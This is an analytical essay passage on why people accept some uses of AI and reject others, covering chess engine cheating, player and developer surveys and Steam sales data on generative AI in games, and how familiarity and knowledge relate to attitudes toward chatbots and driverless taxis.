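Chess players may praise an engine and still want someone banned for using it to cheat. A player who secretly consults one during a game breaks the rules of the International Chess Federation (FIDE), which forbid outside advice. In 2019 the grandmaster Igors Rausis admitted using a phone during a tournament in Strasbourg. FIDE banned him for six years and took away his title.

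Even a suspicion of cheating can cause an uproar. In September 2022 the world champion, Magnus Carlsen, withdrew from a tournament in St. Louis after losing to Hans Niemann, a 19-year-old American, and later accused him of cheating more than he had admitted. Niemann had admitted to cheating in online games when he was younger but denied ever cheating in person, and FIDE's investigation found no proof that he had. Newspapers that rarely cover chess followed the dispute for weeks.

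People object to engine use in chess games because the opponent agreed to play a person. Prize money cannot fully explain the objection, since chess websites also close the accounts of people who use engines in casual games, where the winner gains only a few rating points. The program's features alone cannot explain it either, since people use the same program for analysis.

Correspondence chess, in which players have days to choose each move, supports this reading. The International Correspondence Chess Federation allows players to use engines, and they do so openly. In 1998 Kasparov played a match in Spain in which both players could consult a computer. Computer help is cheating in some kinds of chess and normal in others because the players have agreed to different rules.

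In 1997, Kasparov suspected that a person was secretly helping Deep Blue, the computer he was playing. He objected for the same reason that players now object to opponents who secretly use a computer.

The table compares five uses. The entries are judgements based on the cases above, not survey results.

| Use of a game-playing program | Is it fun? | Does losing cost little? | Do human players keep their audience? | Is it within the rules? | Usual reaction |
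|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing a weakened program | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little objection |
| Checking one's own finished game | Not especially | No game to lose | Yes | Yes | Little objection |
| Open use in correspondence chess | For some | Usually | Yes | Yes | Little objection within that form of chess |
| Secret use in a casual online game | Not for the opponent | Yes | Yes | No | Closed accounts |
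| Secret use in a tournament | Not for the opponent | No | At risk, if viewers stop trusting results | No | Bans and public scandal |

In every row, people accept the use if it is within the rules and object if it is not. Low stakes do not explain the reactions, since people still object to cheating in a casual online game. Fun explains them a little better than it first seems to, because a cheat spoils the opponent's enjoyment. But that explanation depends on whether everyone affected can enjoy the game, which is close to asking whether the game is fair.

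Cheating with an engine involves deception as well as rule-breaking, so objections to it do not fully isolate the effect of rules. In Eriksson and colleagues' study, deception counted against uses of AI even when people saw little risk. Openly using an engine in a game that forbids engines would break the rules without deceiving anyone. Opponents would presumably still object, but they could also stop playing, so there are few cases to learn from.

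### Evidence against entertainment as a general explanation

In experiments published in 2022, Chiara Longoni and Luca Cian found that people preferred recommendations from humans when they wanted pleasure and from AI when they wanted something practical. This suggests that people are not always more relaxed about AI when its purpose is pleasure. The researchers attributed the preference to a common belief that machines are better at judging practical qualities and humans at judging pleasures. The preference disappeared when the AI assisted a human recommender instead of replacing one.

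Those experiments came before ChatGPT, and people have since had much more experience of AI that writes stories and jokes. But a related gap remained in a July 2026 YouGov poll, in which Americans said AI was better than humans on factual questions and worse at creativity. The poll is only loosely comparable because it measured beliefs about ability, not whose recommendations people would follow.

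The result for recommendations is consistent with people's acceptance of game-playing programs. An adviser needs some idea of what tastes good to recommend a cake, whereas the rules of chess define what counts as winning. But the experiments show that a pleasurable purpose does not make people favour AI, and may even make them favour it less if they think the task calls for human feeling.

Chatbots are even harder to explain by entertainment value, because people use them for both fun and work. Tom Roberts, of the University of Exeter, argues in a 2026 study that people accept chatbots as fictional characters, much like those in films and books. The university's *“Fictional” chatbots help explain popularity of artificial intelligence* describes how users can enjoy a chatbot's company and confide in it, yet have few qualms about wiping its memory or switching it off. Roberts thinks these users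 are taking part in make-believe, with little morally at stake.

Similarly, people playing against a computer can treat the program as a rival for an hour without believing that it minds losing. If Roberts is right, chatbots and computer opponents share the quality that is supposed to make games acceptable, yet chatbots meet far more resistance. His argument is a philosophical analysis of why people are comfortable talking to chatbots, so it explains adoption better than acceptability. It also does little to explain why some people refuse to use chatbots.

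Roberts acknowledges that a chatbot, unlike a character in a novel, can comment on today's news and appear to have its own political opinions. He warns that a friendly character could persuade people of things that are false or unethical. A chess engine doesn't pose this risk because its mistakes are limited to chess moves.

People also oppose some uses of AI whose main purpose is enjoyment. Eriksson and colleagues' respondents found a romantic relationship with an AI robot highly unacceptable, and few saw any benefit in it. A person in such a relationship would presumably enjoy it, but the respondents either doubted that or did not count this kind of enjoyment as a benefit.

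## Opposition to generative AI in video games

Video game players have accepted computer-controlled opponents for decades, but many reject games whose art, music or dialogue comes from generative AI. Both uses of AI are meant to entertain, so entertainment value alone does not explain why players accept one and often reject the other.

### Players' views of generative AI

Quantic Foundry, a company that studies why people play games, asked 1,799 players about the use of generative AI in video games between October and December 2025. It found that 85% had a negative view, and 63% chose the most negative answer on the scale. The company has surveyed players for about ten years and has rarely seen answers this lopsided.

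The table compares these results with some from a survey the company ran in 2024. Blockchain is the technology behind cryptocurrencies, and some games use it to let players trade items.

| What players judged | Year | Negative (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI in video games | 2025 | 85 |
| AI-generated dialogue | 2025 | 83 |
| AI-generated quests | 2025 | 77 |
| Generative AI that adjusts a game's difficulty | 2025 | 50 |
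| AI-generated quests or dialogue | 2024 | 46 |
| Blockchain-based games | 2024 | 79 |

The respondents were volunteers who had taken a free online test of their motives for playing and then agreed to answer extra questions. Several news reports wrongly gave the sample as almost two million players, which is roughly how many people have ever taken the test. The volunteers probably care more about games than most players do, so 85% is a poor estimate for all players. The differences between uses of AI are more reliable, because the same people rated every use.

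Players were by far the most receptive to generative AI for dynamic difficulty adjustment, which makes a game harder or easier to suit the player's skill. Of those asked, 26% were positive about this use and 24% were neutral. Players were most negative about its use for artwork, music, sound effects and writing.

Even so, half of the players disliked the idea of AI adjusting the difficulty. Developers have used ordinary software to do this for years, so some players may have been reacting to the words "generative AI" more than to the feature. The survey had no question about difficulty adjustment without generative AI, so its results can't confirm this.

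Opinion seems to have worsened quickly. In 2024, 46% of respondents were negative about AI-generated quests or dialogue. A year or so later, 77% were negative about quests and 83% about dialogue. But the earlier survey combined quests and dialogue in one item within a list of game features, while the later one asked several questions specifically about generative AI, which could have made respondents more critical of each use. These differences probably don't explain the whole increase of more than 30 points, but how much opinion actually changed is uncertain.

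Younger players were more negative than older ones. Among those aged 13 to 17, 3% had a positive view, compared with 7% of those aged 18 to 24 and 22% of those aged 45 or over. Pew found a similar age difference among American adults. Women and non-binary players were about 25–30% more likely than men to choose the most negative answer.

Players' motives mattered less. Players who cared more about making their characters powerful were slightly more positive about AI (a correlation of 0.15), and those who cared more about story or about customising things were slightly more negative (−0.12 for each). Each motive predicts only about 1–2% of the variance in attitudes. These correlations fit the idea that players want to protect the creative parts of games, but people who don't play for the story clearly dislike generative AI too.

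### Steam's disclosure rule

Survey respondents can say they oppose AI without giving anything up, so sales are a better test of how strongly players feel. A rough test is possible on Steam, the online shop for PC games run by the American company Valve, because the shop tells customers which games contain AI-generated material.

In January 2024, Valve introduced a rule requiring developers to declare AI content in their games on Steam. Steamworks Documentation's *Content Survey* describes the form that developers fill in before a game's release. Valve's staff compare the answers with the game. GamingOnLinux's *Valve announces new rules for games with AI content on Steam* (2024) explains that developers must declare both content they made with AI during development and content that AI creates while the game is running. For the second kind, they must also describe how they prevent the AI from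 generating anything illegal. Valve shows much of the declaration on the game's store page.

Valve rewrote Steam's AI disclosure form in January 2026. According to PCGamesN, the form now focuses on AI content that "is consumed by players", such as artwork, sound, narrative and translation, rather than on tools that make developers more efficient. A store page may therefore tell customers that a game's scenery was made with AI but not that AI wrote much of its code.

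### Sales of games that disclose AI

In *AI in Games*, Burton (2025), who works for the games market analysis company Game Oracle, tried to estimate how much using AI reduces a game's sales. Burton studied 9,879 games released on Steam between January and October 2025, excluding free games and spam. Of these, 17.9% disclosed using AI.

Outsiders cannot see how many copies a game has sold, so Burton counted the reviews it received in its first month. Analysts often do this, since a game with more buyers usually gets more reviews. The method works only if buyers of games that use AI are as likely to write a review as other buyers. If anger about AI leads more of them to write reviews, the counts would understate the loss of sales.

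Games that disclosed AI averaged four reviews in their first month, compared with seven for other games, according to Notebookcheck's *Study suggests AI is hurting video game sales*. After Burton adjusted for publisher, genre, release date and the developer's experience, games that disclosed AI had about 53% fewer reviews. The unadjusted gap was about 43%, so the adjustment seems to have widened it. If AI games sold badly mainly because beginners without a publisher had made them, the adjustment should have narrowed the gap.

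The sales penalty for using AI varied. PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam* reports that AI made no difference to low-quality games, which few people buy anyway. Established studios lost the most, and Tech4Gamers' *AI Use In Games Leads To 40-60% Drop In Sales, Study Reveals* quotes Game Oracle's estimate that their sales fell by 40–60%.

A cause that Burton did not measure could have produced the result. For example, a studio short of money might use AI to save on artists and also have nothing to spend on advertising. The lack of advertising would then reduce sales, but the drop would be attributed to AI. Game Oracle calculated that an unmeasured cause could explain away the penalty if it raised the odds of using AI by a factor of 2.7 and also reduced reviews by 22%.

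That second figure looks too low. If a lack of advertising reduced a game's reviews by 22%, it could explain a gap of at most 22%, even if no AI game had advertising and every other game did. To account for the whole 53% penalty, a single cause that a game either has or lacks would need to reduce reviews by at least 53%. Game Oracle's threshold may instead be the point at which the penalty could be due to chance.

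Even the higher threshold is not very reassuring, because sales on Steam are extremely unequal. In *Three years of AI on Steam*, the pseudonymous analyst fragwyz estimates that the top 1% of games earn about 94% of the revenue. Good advertising or a large budget could easily more than double a game's sales, and Game Oracle acknowledges that it could not measure such factors properly.

Burton asked how a developer's use of AI would change the number of reviews a game gets, so the study also cannot show that the disclosure itself puts people off. If AI made the screenshots look dull, for example, buyers could stay away without ever reading the disclosure.

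The analysis by fragwyz covers every game released on Steam over three years. It compares AI games with others released in the same month but does not adjust for the publisher or the developer's experience.

| | Burton | fragwyz |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 9,879 | 53,597 |
| Release dates | January–October 2025 | July 2023–July 2026 |
| Share disclosing AI | 17.9% | About a third of new games by mid-2026 |
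| Measure of success | Reviews in the first month | Reaching 100 reviews, or about 3,000 sales |
| Adjusted for | Publisher, developer experience, genre and release date | Month of release |
| Result for AI games | 53% fewer reviews | Reached 100 reviews at about 55% of the rate of other games |

The two results are similar, but they measure different things, and their main weakness is that neither accounts for budgets. The census also shows that the gap has not narrowed in two years. AI games' share of sales has grown over that time, but mainly because developers have released more of them.

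Studies that rely on disclosures can also miss games that use AI. In the census, 22% of AI games with significant revenue added the disclosure after release, many of them around the time Valve rewrote the form in January 2026. Burton's study came out the month before, so it probably counted some successful AI games as free of AI, which would make the penalty look larger than it was. These late disclosures could allow a better test of whether the label itself deters buyers. If it does, a game's sales should fall faster than usual after the label appears, even though the game has not changed.

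Many people still buy games that use generative AI. The estimate in GamesRadar+'s *Steam games that openly use generative AI earned $660 million this year* includes *Call of Duty: Black Ops 6*, whose series was a hit long before generative AI. The shooting game *Arc Raiders* used text-to-speech software for voice lines and was a huge success. A PCGamesN writer expected such uses to continue but didn't feel great about it.

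Buyers also tend to like these games. According to Notebookcheck, among games with at least 100 reviews, the average share of positive reviews was 84.6% for those that disclosed AI and 88.3% for the rest. People who detest AI presumably avoided many of these games, so the ratings do not contradict Quantic Foundry's survey. But a difference of under four points suggests that AI content does not spoil a game for most people who buy it.

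Using AI probably reduces sales of some games, particularly those from studios that players already follow. The loss may well be smaller than 53%, and it is certainly much smaller than it would be if the 85% of players with a negative view refused to buy.

### Developers' views

The Game Developers Conference (GDC), an annual industry event, surveys people who make games. *GDC survey captures changing game professional views of AI adoption* (Takahashi, 2026) reports that the latest results, from November 2026, come from more than 2,600 professionals in 69 countries. About 63% of them live in the United States, so American opinion strongly influences the totals.

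GamesRadar+'s *More game devs are using gen AI compared to last year* reports that 55% of developers surveyed thought generative AI was having a negative effect on the industry, 35% thought its effect was mixed and 8% thought it was positive. In 2024, only 18% called it negative and 21% positive. Yet 40%, including some critics, now use generative AI in their work, up from 36% a year earlier. A small group said they did not want to use it but had to.

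Changes in the survey may explain part of the rise in negative opinion. In GDC's surveys, the negative share was 18% in 2024, 30% in 2025 and 52% in January 2026. The largest jump coincided with a redesign of the survey, and GamesBeat's *State of Game Industry survey sheds light on layoffs, GenAI views* notes that year-on-year comparisons were avoided because the new version was so different. Opinion has clearly worsened since 2024, but the survey cannot show exactly how fast.

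Developers who use AI mostly use it for work that players won't see or hear. Of these developers, 73% use it for research or brainstorming, 62% for analysing and summarising data and 56% for code. Only 8% use it for finished art or other material that goes into the game. This matches what players object to, though it may also reflect the quality of the tools. Respondents were especially critical of AI features that players use directly, and a tenth opposed any use of generative AI.

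Artists and writers had the most negative views in the January survey. Image and text generators most obviously imitate their work, so artists and writers have more to lose and are better at judging the results.

Attitudes may also depend on experience. *Adoption Attitudes toward Generative AI in the Game Development Industry* (Sikorski, Matulewski and Czerwonka, 2026), a study of 175 students and game workers, found that professionals with little experience were the most negative, more so than students. Attitudes were positive among people with about five or more years in the industry. Beginners may fear that AI will take over the simple tasks through which they learn the job. But the study compared different people instead of following the same ones over time, so the pattern may also arise because people who disliked AI left the industry before reaching five years.

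### Objections and studios' replies

Players and developers give four main reasons for opposing generative AI in games: it was trained on other people's work without permission, it threatens jobs, it lets studios sell games made with little effort, and it removes the human author.

**Training material.** Image and text generators learn from very large collections of existing work, and many of the artists and writers who made that work never agreed to this use. One developer quoted in 80 Level's *GDC Survey* said "AI is theft", while another called the opposition a "moral panic". A player commenting on Quantic Foundry's results predicted that wider use of AI would entrench the objection, because the objection is to how companies built the models. On this view, the quality of a generated picture does not make it more acceptable.

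**Jobs.** Studios have cut many jobs in recent years. GamesRadar+'s *34% of game devs were laid off in the past 2 years* also reports that more than 80% were concerned about their future in games. AI did not necessarily cause these layoffs, but people who have just seen colleagues lose their jobs have good reason to distrust a tool meant to save labour. Some players share the concern, although their own jobs are not at stake.

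Reddit users associate AI disclosures with "AI slop", meaning careless generated material, and see them as a sign of cost-cutting. Some games fit the description. PC Gamer's *Steam Week in Review* describes *Android Who Dreams of Stars*, whose developer disclosed AI in its artwork, sound, story, translation and store page. The complaint is partly about who benefits. One player objected that studios use AI to save money and still charge €70 for the game. Disclosures may be so unpopular partly because players treat them as a sign of how much care went into the rest of the game.

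**Human authorship.** Some players want to know that a person made the art they see in a game. When the role-playing game *Shrine's Legacy* came out in October 2025, it received negative reviews that accused it of using AI. Its developer denied this, according to Vice's *Steam Reviews Have a Serious AI Problem That Needs to Be Fixed*. If the denial is true, the reviewers may have reacted to a mistaken belief about who made the game, or they may have disliked the art first and then assumed that AI had made it. Experiments that show people identical pictures with and without an AI label can separate these possibilities better than reviews can.

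Many studios reply that people still do the creative work. The disclosure for a remake of *Tomb Raider* limited AI to early exploration and temporary material but still caused an outcry, according to Techdirt's *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI, Everyone Freaks, Crystal Dynamics Responds* (2026). Other studios give in to objections. ScreenHub's *Steam’s Generative AI disclosure use is reportedly up 800% in 2025* reports that Frontier Developments removed generative AI from *Jurassic World Evolution 3* after a long dispute with players.

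Small studios also argue that AI lets them make games they could not otherwise afford. One developer, responding to Quantic Foundry's article, described a team of six spending three years and more than $2 million on a game. The team uses AI to generate early sketches of armour and characters, before an artist makes the final models, and to revise dialogue in minutes when a writer would take days. The developer said that AI extends the team's skills and does not replace anyone. This is a reasonable response to the charge of low effort, but it is weaker on jobs, since a writer might have been paid for the days saved. It also does not address how the AI company obtained its training material.

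Tim Sweeney, the head of the games company Epic, rejects the disclosure rule as pointless, while some players want Steam to go further and let them hide AI games, as Buckley reports in *Reddit users call for a way to hide Steam games*. The census suggests that studios with more to lose word their disclosures more carefully. Among AI games with at least 1,000 reviews, 59% of disclosures played down the role of AI with words such as "assist", compared with 41% among those with fewer than 50 reviews.

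Notebookcheck found that Reddit users were generally more tolerant of AI for coding and debugging than of AI art or voices. Objections about jobs and training material cannot fully explain this difference, since AI can also replace programmers and learned to code from code that other people wrote. Perhaps players know less about how coding tools work, or notice code only when it fails. They may also believe that a person should create a game's art and writing, but not mind if AI writes the code that loads saved games.

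### The limits of entertainment value as an explanation

Generated art and computer opponents both exist to entertain the player, but people react to them very differently, so an entertaining purpose is not enough to make a use of AI acceptable. This comparison is stronger than one between a chess engine and a chatbot, because both uses can appear in the same game, bought by the same person for the same reason.

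Comparing generative AI with computer opponents still doesn't control for several differences. Computer opponents usually follow rules that the game's own developers wrote, so they raise no question about training material, and they seldom do work that a studio would otherwise pay an artist for. Players have also known them much longer. The evidence that players dislike generative AI comes from surveys, while their acceptance of computer opponents is only an inference.

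In procedural generation, software builds maps or levels from rules set by the developers, so that each game can be different. Some players who criticised generative AI in response to Quantic Foundry's article defended this technique, and one pointed to its long history. A few comments cannot show what most players think, but they suggest that it matters whether people wrote the rules and whether the system learned from other artists' work.

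Players may reject generated dialogue because they expect it to be boring, and accept difficulty adjustment because it could make a game more fun. The success of *Arc Raiders* suggests that many people will put up with AI voices in a game they enjoy. Enjoyment may therefore explain why people buy a game with AI in it better than it explains whether they think the studio should have used AI. Players who call AI art theft would probably still call it theft if the game were good.

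## Familiarity with AI and its limits as an explanation

Chess players have had strong engines for decades, while most people first encountered chatbots in late 2022 or later. If familiarity makes people accept a technology, opposition to chatbots should fade as people get used to them. This has happened with driverless taxis in at least one city. So far, though, Americans have become more concerned about AI even though they use chatbots far more than they did a few years ago.

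### Three ways familiarity could work

Familiarity could change opinion through mere exposure, which is the tendency to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, even without learning anything about them. In 1968 the American psychologist Robert Zajonc showed people nonsense words, Chinese-like characters and photographs of strangers up to 25 times each. People tended to give higher ratings to the ones they had seen more often. But these items were fairly neutral, and later experiments suggest that repetition increases liking less, or even reduces it, for things people dislike from the start.

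People may also lose mistaken fears by using a technology. A nervous passenger who rides safely in a driverless taxi has learned something about its safety. *Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier research suggesting that direct experience makes people rely more on their own judgement and less on other people's opinions. Experience can correct a fear in this way only if the fear is mistaken and using the technology can test it.

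People may also stop calling a technology AI once it is established. The computer scientist Larry Tesler joked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. If the public thinks this way, opinion of "AI" may never improve, because people stop thinking of each system as AI as they come to accept it.

These processes should have different effects. Mere exposure should affect bystanders as well as users, while correcting fears should mostly affect users. Relabelling would change what people mean by AI without changing what they think of any particular system.

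### Experience and acceptability

Eriksson and colleagues asked Americans to judge 100 ways of using and treating AI, and also asked about their experience with it. Respondents with more experience of AI in general were somewhat more accepting of the items they rated, with a correlation of 0.22.

Experience of a particular use was usually a better guide to whether someone accepted it. The median correlation between experience and acceptance, calculated separately for each item, was 0.34 for personal uses, 0.21 for organisations' uses and 0.22 for ways of treating AI. Experience therefore predicts about 12% of the variance in people's ratings of a typical personal use and about 4% for a typical organisational use.

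The link between experience and acceptability is much stronger when comparing uses than when comparing people. Within each of the three groups of items, average experience and average acceptability correlated at between 0.68 and 0.73. Drafting emails and summarising meetings, for instance, was one of the most familiar uses and one of the most acceptable. Hardly anyone reported having had a romance with a robot, which was one of the least acceptable uses.

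People with more experience of a use also tended to see more benefit in it and less risk, dishonesty and unnaturalness. The researchers estimated how much these judgements explain the link between experience and acceptability by comparing the link before and after adding the five moral qualities to the equation. On average, the qualities accounted for 43.9% of the link, with a margin of error from 30.1% to 57.7%. This fits the idea that experience corrects fears, but leaves about half the link unexplained.

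None of these figures shows that experience causes acceptance, because people try what they already approve of. For personal uses, respondents reported their experience partly by agreeing or disagreeing with the statement "I personally do this". Someone who finds robot romance repugnant will not do it, so the correlation would appear even if experience never changed anyone's mind. The 43.9% figure has the same weakness, because a person who likes AI is more likely both to use it and to see benefits in it.

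The correlation is weaker for organisational uses than for personal ones, which suggests that some of it arises because people who approve of AI choose to use it. Someone can decide whether to ask a chatbot for dietary advice, but has little say in whether a company answers the phone with one. The correlation of 0.21 for organisational uses is therefore better evidence that experience itself affects approval, although people who like AI may also seek out employers that use it.

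Eriksson and colleagues suggest there may be a feedback loop in which people adopt uses of AI they find acceptable and then find them even more acceptable. A survey taken at one time cannot test this. Researchers would need to follow the same people for months, or give a randomly chosen half of them a tool.

### Familiarity with the task

Familiarity with AI and familiarity with the job it takes over may have opposite effects on people's support for using it. Horowitz and colleagues looked for both effects in surveys of 1,000 Americans in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020. Respondents said how much they supported self-driving vehicles, surgery by machine, autonomous weapons and automated cyber defence.

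In 2020 the researchers also scored each person from 0 to 5 on their use and knowledge of AI. High scores were associated with 9% more support for vehicles than low scores, 10% more for surgery and 6% more for cyber defence, but not with significantly more support for weapons. Use of AI accounted for these results. Knowledge made no significant difference, possibly because the test questions were too hard.

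One measure of use was whether people thought they used algorithms when a service such as Netflix recommended films or music. Those who thought so were more supportive of autonomous surgery. Film recommendations seem unlikely to teach anyone about surgery, so part of the link probably reflects a general liking for technology.

Horowitz and colleagues also expected people to resist handing over a task they were used to doing themselves. Ride-hailing passengers already let someone else drive, and as the researchers expected, they were more likely to support self-driving vehicles: between 62% and 67% of people who had used ride-hailing apps before the pandemic did so, compared with 42% of those who never had. The difference remained after adjusting for age, education and other characteristics.

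The evidence that familiarity with a task makes people view its automation less favorably is much weaker. People with a driving licence gave self-driving vehicles an average of 2.37 out of 4, compared with 2.52 among people without one, but only 123 people had no licence and the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also predicted more support for autonomous surgery than for autonomous vehicles, because many people drive but patients don't perform their own surgery. Support was about the same for both.

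The idea may still be right in some fields, such as art and writing for video games. But the people who know that work best also have the most to lose, so their hostility to generative AI does not show the effect of familiarity alone.

### Knowledge of AI

Most people expect those who know more about AI to be more eager to use it. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) surveyed four groups, and between 64% and 74% of each predicted this. All 36 executives at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

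Across seven studies, researchers found that people who knew more about AI tended to be less receptive to it. In one study, 234 American students took a 25-question test about AI and then rated how much they would rely on a chatbot for four writing assignments, from not at all (1) to submitting its work unchanged (5). On average, a student with ten more correct answers gave a rating about half a point lower. A comparison of 27 countries showed a similar pattern, which remained after the researchers adjusted for income, education and life expectancy.

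Tully and colleagues think people who know less about AI are more open to using it because it seems magical to them. A program that writes a love poem is more awe-inspiring to someone who imagines it has feelings. If so, the pattern should disappear for tasks that do not seem to need human qualities. In their last study, with 1,006 people, it reversed for those tasks, and people who knew more about AI were more inclined to choose it over a human. They were less inclined to choose it for tasks that seemed to call for distinctly human qualities.

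The people who knew less about AI were more open to using it, even though they thought it less capable and less ethical and were more afraid of its effect on humanity. "Receptivity" in this research means a tendency to use AI, which is closer to adoption than to acceptability, so the studies do not show that knowing less about AI makes people think a use of it is right.

The result may also apply less to chatbots than to other tools. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) reanalysed the one study that measured past use of real products, in which 401 people reported how often they had used five kinds of AI tool. For image generators, health apps and two other kinds of tool that most respondents had never tried, people whose knowledge was one standard deviation higher had about a third lower odds of having used them. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, knowledge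 was not significantly linked to use after adjusting for age, income and other characteristics, though a weak link appeared with the original study's adjustments.

Careless answers could explain some of this. Someone who clicks at random will do badly on a knowledge test and also report using tools that most people have never tried. In the student study, 42% of participants failed an attention check, but excluding them did not change the conclusion.

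Using AI does not seem to teach people much about it. In the summer 2026 Rutgers survey, people judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Daily users got 49% right, and all adults averaged 48%. Yet 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. Experience and knowledge are evidently different, so it is consistent that people with more experience of AI are more accepting of it while people who know more about it are often more reluctant.

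### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are the best available test of how familiarity affects acceptance over time, because they arrive in one city after another. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

People who live where robotaxis operate are more favourable to them. *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* (Kothari) reports a survey of more than 3,000 Americans published in January 2026. The consumer research company J.D. Power (2024) measured confidence in riding in a fully automated vehicle among people who had never done so. The table compares answers from areas with and without a robotaxi service, except that J.D. Power's second figure covers non-riders in the general population.

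| Source | Answer | With service (%) | Without service (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kothari | Driverless taxis should be legal | 52 | 34 |
| Kothari | Parents who would let their children ride in one | 30 | 12 |
| Kothari | Women more concerned about the technology's safety than about harassment or assault by a human driver | 56 | 69 |
| J.D. Power | Non-riders confident about riding | 34 | 20 |

People in places without an autonomous taxi service are often wary of the cars. In New York City, only 32% of 500 people surveyed in January 2026 were interested in riding in an autonomous taxi (City & State, 2026). *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey* (Wilson, 2026) reports that people in Toronto were willing to let Waymo test its cars in November only with a human driver at the wheel.

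Comparisons between cities cannot show that Waymo's taxis changed anyone's mind, because the company chooses where to operate and may prefer places where residents and officials already welcome new technology. Austin, for example, had the service before Dallas and Houston did. In a campaign group's survey described in FOX 4's *Poll*, 36% of people in Austin thought autonomous vehicles were safe, compared with 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston. But Austin is also a centre of the technology industry, so the gap may have existed before the taxis arrived.

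Polls of a single city over time provide better evidence. GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) reports that support for driverless passenger services in San Francisco rose from 44% in September 2023 to 67% in July 2025, while opposition fell from 51% to 29%. The question measures acceptability directly because it is about whether to allow the vehicles on the city's roads.

GrowSF is an advocacy group, and its first poll was taken after driverless cars had begun carrying passengers in San Francisco, so it does not show opinion before launch. GrowSF's *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025) attributes some of the earlier scepticism to incidents involving Cruise, a rival company that has since left the business. Opinion may have improved partly because Cruise's cars were no longer on the road.

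A newer poll found less enthusiasm for self-driving cars, but opinion was still favourable overall. In a 2026 *San Francisco Chronicle* report carried by Mass Transit, 42% of 1,077 registered voters called the cars a good thing, 39% had mixed feelings and 18% reacted negatively. This poll offered a middle answer, so its results do not mean that support has fallen since 2025. They do show that people who see the same cars every day can disagree about them. Among self-described progressives, 25% were favourable and 30% were against, while among moderates 54% were favourable and 10% were against.

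Denver could provide the missing comparison. Axios' *Poll* (2026) reports that, weeks before Waymo opened there, 10% of 400 likely voters had already ridden in a driverless taxi, 32% had not but were likely to, and 58% had not and were unlikely to. Asking the same questions again in a year or two would show whether opinion changed after the taxis arrived.

Having ridden in a driverless car is associated with a much bigger difference in opinion than living near one. In J.D. Power's study, confidence was 76% among people who had ridden in a driverless taxi, 42 points higher than among non-riders in cities with a service. In a February Pew survey, 40% of riders said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in a driverless car, compared with 5% of everyone else (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*).

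This pattern is more consistent with riders' fears being corrected than with mere exposure, but riders also choose to ride, and many were probably less afraid to begin with. In a national survey of 8,567 people, the TBD National Center found that 10.2% of men and 4.1% of women had ridden in a self-driving car, and that riding was most common among people aged 25 to 44 and those with a master's degree or higher.

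The supporters' own reasons are more helpful. When GrowSF asked San Franciscans why they supported driverless cars, the most common answer, given by 30%, was that they were safer than human driving. There is some support for this view. According to Axios, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four cities. Anyone who feared that the cars would be more dangerous than ordinary ones was mistaken, and two years of watching them could have corrected that fear.

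Even so, a local service does not reassure everyone. LAist reports that in Los Angeles County, where anyone has been able to use Waymo since November 2024, only 5% of residents had taken a driverless vehicle in the past year and 9% felt safe using one. However, only 12% felt safe using ride-hailing apps with human drivers.

National opinion has changed much less than San Francisco's. Bishop found that 71% of Americans would be not too or not at all comfortable riding in a driverless car. The Miami Herald reports that the share who told Gallup that driverless vehicles were the safest option fell from 18% in 2018 to 13% in October 2025, although more people expected such cars to become common soon. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) reports that Americans' impression of the company declined in 2026 even as more of them considered using it.

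### More use without less concern

Concern about AI grew as people started to use chatbots and has not fallen since, which is the main difficulty for familiarity as a general explanation. The table shows results from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) for the question about the increased use of AI in daily life.

| Survey | More concerned than excited (%) | Equally concerned and excited (%) | More excited than concerned (%) |
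|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Nearly all of the 15-point rise came in the eight months after December 2022. OpenAI had released ChatGPT at the end of November, and in the spring of 2023 prominent researchers and company leaders publicly warned that AI could threaten humanity. The 2021 question was worded slightly differently, but this cannot explain the rise, because the December 2022 question, which produced the 38% figure, already used the current wording.

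Concern about AI has hardly changed since 2023, although use has grown. Rutgers found that the share of adults who had used at least one major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72% in the summer of 2026. The Pew figures show no sign that growing use has made the public as a whole less concerned, though familiarity might be reassuring people while bad news about AI alarms them, with the two effects cancelling out. Among video game players, opinion of generative AI seems to have become much worse over a similar period.

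Worry is also common among the people who use AI most. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users said they were worried about AI, compared with 50% of all adults. The share of all adults who were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30%.

Other measures show large differences between users and non-users. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 1,090 Americans in November 2025 for its *AI Adoption Report* (2026).

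| Personal use of AI | Some or a lot of trust in information from AI (%) | AI will make society better (%) | AI will make society worse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 80 | 66 | 31 |
| Weekly | 73 | 50 | 47 |
| Occasional | 56 | 30 | 63 |
| Never | 20 | 19 | 65 |

NORC concludes that trust and use seem to reinforce each other, but the table could equally be explained by people who already trust AI being more likely to use it. The results are also compatible with the Rutgers survey, since a person can expect AI to improve society on balance and still worry about it.

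If using AI daily made people as optimistic as daily users now are, optimism should have grown with the number of users. NORC's surveys are a poor test of this. The share of Americans who expected AI to make society better was 37% in both August and November 2025, but the number of users barely grew between those months. Most of that year's growth in users came between April and August, and NORC did not ask the question in April.

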